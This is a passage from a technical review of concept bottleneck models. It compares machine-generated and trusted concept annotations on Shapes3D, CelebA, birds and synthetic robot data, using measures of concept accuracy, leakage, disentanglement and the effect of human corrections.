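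The labels in the three datasets are not equally trustworthy. Shapes3D has computer-drawn scenes of one object in a room, and the task is to say whether the object is a red pill. Its 42 concepts are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The labels come from the program that drew the scenes, so they are correct. CelebA has photographs of celebrities labelled with 39 attributes, and the task is to predict the person's gender. Some of these attributes, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion. The third is the familiar bird dataset, in which all birds of a species have the same labels for the 112 attributes.

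### How well the models annotate

Before training any classifier, Debole and colleagues compared the machine annotations with the trusted ones. They tested CLIP, which LaBo and Label-free CBM rely on; Grounding DINO, VLG-CBM's object detector; and LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about pictures. Precision is the share of the machine's answers that match the trusted labels, and recall is the share of the trusted labels that the machine reproduces.

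| Annotator | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Random answers provide a baseline for these scores. For faces and birds, the figures seem to be averages over "present" and "absent" answers, so a coin toss would score about 0.5. If so, CLIP's 0.53 and 0.58 on the birds are only a little better than guessing. The Shapes3D figures seem to count "present" answers only. Each scene has exactly five of the 42 concepts, so random answers would have a precision of about 0.12, and LLaVA-Phi3 did no better than that. Grounding DINO's recall of 0.64 on Shapes3D is less impressive given its precision of 0.18, because together they imply that it marked roughly 40 percent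 of all concepts as present.

Debole and colleagues gave two of the annotators extra information. CLIP produces similarity scores rather than answers, so they used some of the trusted labels to fit a cut-off for each concept. They also told LLaVA-Phi3 the class of each image before asking about a concept, and a model given the class "cardinal" can answer "red" without using the image.

Surprisingly, Grounding DINO agreed almost perfectly with the bird labels, on attributes as fine as "buff nape", though it did barely better than chance on faces. One possible explanation is that VLG-CBM usually gives the detector only the concepts listed for the image's own class. If the lists for the 200 species came from the trusted labels, the detector could rarely report a concept that the species lacks. Such lists would reveal much less in the other two datasets, which have only two classes each. This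 is a guess, but someone should rule it out before citing 0.97 as evidence that detectors can replace annotators.

### Right answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained the classifiers. They used an F1 score to measure how well each one predicts the class, and an AUC averaged over the concepts to measure how well its concept scores match the trusted labels. According to the paper, this AUC is the AUROC, for which chance is 0.5, but many of the published values are far below that. Taken literally, a value of 0.31 would mean that the concept scores are systematically backwards and that reversing them would give 0.69.

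*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, makes a different reading much more likely. It reports nearly identical class predictions for what appear to be the same models, but much higher concept AUCs.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC, first paper | Concept AUC, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | trusted labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
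| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| CelebA | trusted labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Birds | trusted labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

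The older figures look like areas under the precision–recall curve. Chance on that measure is the share of images that show the concept, which is about 0.12 on Shapes3D, 0.22 on CelebA and 0.20 on the birds. Every value in the older column is above these levels, so Label-free CBM's concept scores on Shapes3D, at 0.31, are weak but better than random.

The main finding holds under either interpretation. On Shapes3D, Label-free CBM detects the red pill almost as reliably as the model trained on trusted labels, although its scores don't reliably show which colours and shapes are in the scene. On CelebA, all three machine-annotated models predict gender slightly better than the model with trusted labels, but their concepts are much worse. The most extreme case is the birds, where Label-free CBM matches the trusted-label model at naming species, but the follow-up reports a concept AUC of 0.45,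 slightly worse than guessing.

The last result doesn't quite represent the method as published. Debole and colleagues switched off Label-free CBM's filters so that all the models would keep the same concepts. One of those filters removes units that match CLIP badly, and it might have removed many of the poor units in this result. With the filters on, a user would have had better units but fewer of the concepts they asked for.

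The models differ in more than their annotations. The trusted-label model adjusts part of its image network during training, while Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM put a new layer on top of a fixed one, and LaBo uses CLIP's similarities as they are. The fairest comparison is with the model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers, which has the same image network as the trusted-label model and differs mainly in the annotation. On the birds, replacing the trusted labels with LLaVA-Phi3's answers lowered the class F1 only from 0.69 to 0.66, but the concept AUC (older figures) fell from 0.91 to 0.43. The annotation therefore makes a large difference to the concepts but very little to the class predictions.

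### Leakage, entanglement and impurity

An accurate concept score can still carry information it shouldn't, so Debole and colleagues used three further measures. Their leakage measure asks whether the predicted concepts reveal more about the class than the true ones do. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. It then trains two simple classifiers on the first concept alone, then on the first two, and so on up to all *k*. One classifier gets the true values and the other the model's scores. If $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{pred}}$ are their F1 scores with $\ell$ concepts, then

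$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_\ell^{\text{pred}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\, 0\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \big(1 - F_\ell^{\text{true}}\big)}$$

The denominator is the total room for improvement over the true concepts, and the numerator is the improvement the predicted concepts achieve. Suppose there are three concepts, and the true values give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, while the predicted ones give 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The gains are 0.2, 0.1 and 0 (the third score fell, so it counts as no gain), which total 0.3. The room for improvement is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so the leakage is 0.3.

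Shapes3D shows why the sorting matters. The colour of the floor has nothing to do with whether the object is a red pill, so the true floor colours are useless for finding red pills. If a model's scores for floor colours still help to find them, the scores must contain information about the object.

Disentanglement measures whether each score is about one thing. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict the true concepts from the model's scores. The score for "green object" has a disentanglement of 1 if the trees use it only to predict green objects, and 0 if they use it equally for every concept. On Shapes3D, the trees also used the "green object" scores of LaBo and Label-free CBM to predict green floors, lime floors, green walls and lime walls. CLIP apparently detects that something in the picture is greenish, but not which thing.

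The impurity score corrects for the fact that real concepts often go together. Lipstick and heavy make-up are correlated in CelebA's photographs, so even perfect scores for one would help to predict the other. Impurity therefore measures the difference between the forest's reliance on the model's scores and its reliance on the true values. The best possible score is zero. The trusted-label model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and the others scored between 0.10 and 0.20.

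The table shows leakage first (lower is better), then disentanglement (higher is better).

| Annotation | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted labels | 0.18 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.75 |
| LaBo | 0.81 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.01 / 0.19 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.21 | 0.02 / 0.60 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.27 |

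The model trained on the trusted labels is better disentangled than the others on every dataset, but it does not always leak less. It leaks on all three datasets, about as much as LaBo on CelebA and more than any other model on the bird dataset. The published version of the paper therefore concludes that the two kinds of model have comparable levels of leakage, depending on the dataset.

Low leakage can be a symptom of failure, though, because scores that contain no information can't leak any. VLG-CBM's leakage of 0.06 on Shapes3D goes with a class F1 of 0.52, hardly better than never finding a pill. When Debole and colleagues tested their leakage measure on simulated concepts, it stayed at or below about 0.02 for random or noisy concepts and rose to 0.96 for concepts that were mostly a copy of the class.

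Another reason the bird figures are low is that the measure uses the trusted labels as its baseline, and the species-wide labels already identify the species. The measure therefore misses the kind of leakage that the audit of the bird data found.

LLaVA-Phi3's score of 0.99 on CelebA probably comes from the prompt, which gave the model the person's gender, the class label in that dataset, before it answered questions about beards and lipstick. Each of the 39 units trained on such answers can do well by learning to recognise gender.

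Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so those three mostly agree on which concepts are bad. Leakage went instead with class F1, at 0.64. (The 75 are five repeats each of 15 combinations of model and dataset, so they are much less informative than 75 independent models would be.)

### Measuring leakage in bits

The measure above depends on how much a linear classifier can extract. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) instead define leakage using mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. A learned concept leaks information about the task, or about other concepts, if it has more mutual information with the class, or with those concepts, than the true concept has.

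In one of their examples, the class is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing the true value of the first concept then yields 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the class. If the learned score for the first concept is slightly higher whenever the second is present, it can yield up to the full 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 are leakage. When Parisini and colleagues trained such a model with little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores for the first concept came to resemble the class more than the concept.

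Their scores were better than earlier measures, including the impurity score that Debole and colleagues use, at predicting how models respond to corrections. This is the right thing to predict because a person who corrects a concept needs the final layer to respond to the concept, not to other information hidden in it.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: concept scores with too much room for extra information, a list that omits concepts the task needs, a final layer of the wrong form, and too little training on the concepts themselves. All four can occur without a machine annotator. Missing concepts may well explain the trusted-label model's 0.41 on CelebA, because 39 attributes don't fully determine a person's gender and the photograph contains many other clues. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts about a local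 biopsy. It has no concept for whether the cancer has spread, so it may learn to encode that information in the score for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for no medical reason.

### A few hundred trusted labels

If machine annotation gives poor concepts and trusted annotation costs too much, one can try a little of the latter. *Concepts Worth Having* does this with a method called VH-CBM. It ignores CLIP's opinion on whether a phrase fits an image, and uses CLIP only to place images in a space where similar ones lie close together. People annotate some of the images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process extends their answers to the rest. Two images with vectors $z$ and $z'$ influence each other in proportion to

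$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

so an annotated image counts for a lot nearby and for almost nothing far away. The method learns $\alpha$ and $\rho$, which set the strength and reach of this influence. Far from any annotated image it also reports that it is uncertain, and it uses this to decide which concept of which image a person should annotate next.

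The experiments began with 40 annotated images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table gives concept AUCs, where chance is 0.5 here. The skin-lesion dataset is new, and its seven "concepts" are the types of lesion. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Concept labels from | Shapes3D | CelebA | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
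| the best of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 340 images, ordinary concept model | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 340 images, VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 340 images, VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| all training images, ordinary concept model | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The second row, an ordinary concept model with 340 annotated images, is more informative than the new method's results. On three of the four datasets, it beat every model that had machine annotations for the entire training set by a wide margin. The exception is the bird dataset, where the machine annotations came from Grounding DINO, whose labels are suspiciously good. The gain from the Gaussian process is smaller. With DINOv3, a recent image network trained without text, a plain linear classifier on the image vectors matched or beat VH-CBM on CelebA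 and skin lesions.

VH-CBM's scores are also much better calibrated, meaning that concepts with a score of 0.8 are present about 80 percent of the time. Its calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the ordinary model trained on all the trusted labels. Someone who has time to check only a few concepts can therefore use the scores to find the doubtful ones.

Annotating 340 bird images still requires about 38,000 individual answers, compared with more than half a million for the whole training set. The birds are also an easy case because every image of a species has the same labels. A random 340 photographs will include about 160 of the 200 species, so for most test images the method already has the exact answers for that species and only needs to recognise which species it is.

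### When corrections make things worse

Real datasets leave some doubt about what the right concepts are. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept models since 2020. They found that 72 of the papers used the bird dataset, which they list as having noisy, missing and subjective annotations. So they created their own data, for which they know both the concepts and the rule that connects them to the class.

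The dataset consists of pictures of cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts that can vary, such as a head that is square or round. The researchers chose a formula that uses some of these parts to calculate the probability that a robot is a Glorp. They trained concept models with five sets of concepts and then corrected every doubtful concept to its true value. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88 percent of the time.

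| Concepts | Accuracy before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| those an annotator would list from examples | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| the same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The model in the last three rows is Label-free CBM. It performs worse when given the true concept values, in one case almost as badly as chance. The second and third rows use the same twelve concepts, and after correction both models receive the true values for them, so they then differ only in their weights. The weights that work for CLIP's scores are evidently wrong for the concepts those scores are supposed to represent.

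Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changed no yes to a no, or the reverse, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on the decimals. Part of the fall may have come from giving the final layer rounded values that were absent from its training. They observed the same drop on two real datasets. This drop is more damaging than low concept accuracy, because the main purpose of a concept model is to let people correct concepts by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues fixed individual mistakes this way in their ImageNet model, but they chose the cases, and a few good corrections don't establish that corrections help on average.

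Concepts chosen by hand can also be incomplete. The training pictures contained only six of ten kinds of foot, so an annotator working from them would miss the other four. Correcting the listed concepts can't supply a missing one. Even after every listed concept was set to its true value, the model in the second row was right 77 percent of the time on robots with an unfamiliar kind of foot, compared with 92 percent on the other robots.

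The robots also show why an annotator's average accuracy can mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model make the corrections from the picture, and compared it with a simulated expert. Both were right about 80 percent of the time. But with the concepts from the first two rows, the expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the improvement that perfect ones would have, and the language model's only 11 percent. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly, while the language model was guessing on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the result reversed. Averages over all concepts, like those in the first table of this section, don't show which concepts an annotator gets wrong.

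Small errors also add up when a decision depends on many concepts. In a second benchmark, a model must decide whether a filled-in Sudoku is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, about a quarter of valid boards will have at least one concept wrong, and at 3 percent more than half will. With sharp images, the ordinary concept model could decide 80 percent of boards by itself at 99 percent accuracy. With blurred images, each concept was only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards the model could decide at that level fell to 59 percent.

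### Newer annotators

The Shapes3D figures almost certainly understate what machine annotation could now achieve, since current models can name the colour of a floor in a simple drawing. CLIP dates from 2021, and Debole and colleagues picked LLaVA-Phi3 partly because it takes little compute to run. They mention that a larger model such as Llama 3.2 Vision might annotate better, but they didn't try one.

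Researchers have begun to build concept models with stronger annotators. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a language model that accepts images names a network's sparse features and annotates them on a selection of pictures, and the resulting classifier predicts its concepts better than earlier ones did. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a fine-tuned model to describe the concepts in words, and reports accurate concept predictions on both synthetic and real data. Neither result is a substitute for repeating Debole and colleagues' comparison with a current model. That comparison would be hard to run for concepts taken from a network's own features, because there are no trusted labels for them, as *Concepts Worth Having* notes of such methods.

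Better annotation would fix only some of these problems. Shapes3D's own labels are perfect, yet the model trained on them still had a leakage of 0.18. A concept list that lacks the right foot shapes stays incomplete however well a model annotates the images. On the birds, a stronger model could improve its score just by recognising more species and reproducing their labels from memory. Testing whether a new model annotates what is in the picture would require labels for individual photographs, or invented objects like the robots, for which it has no labels to recall.
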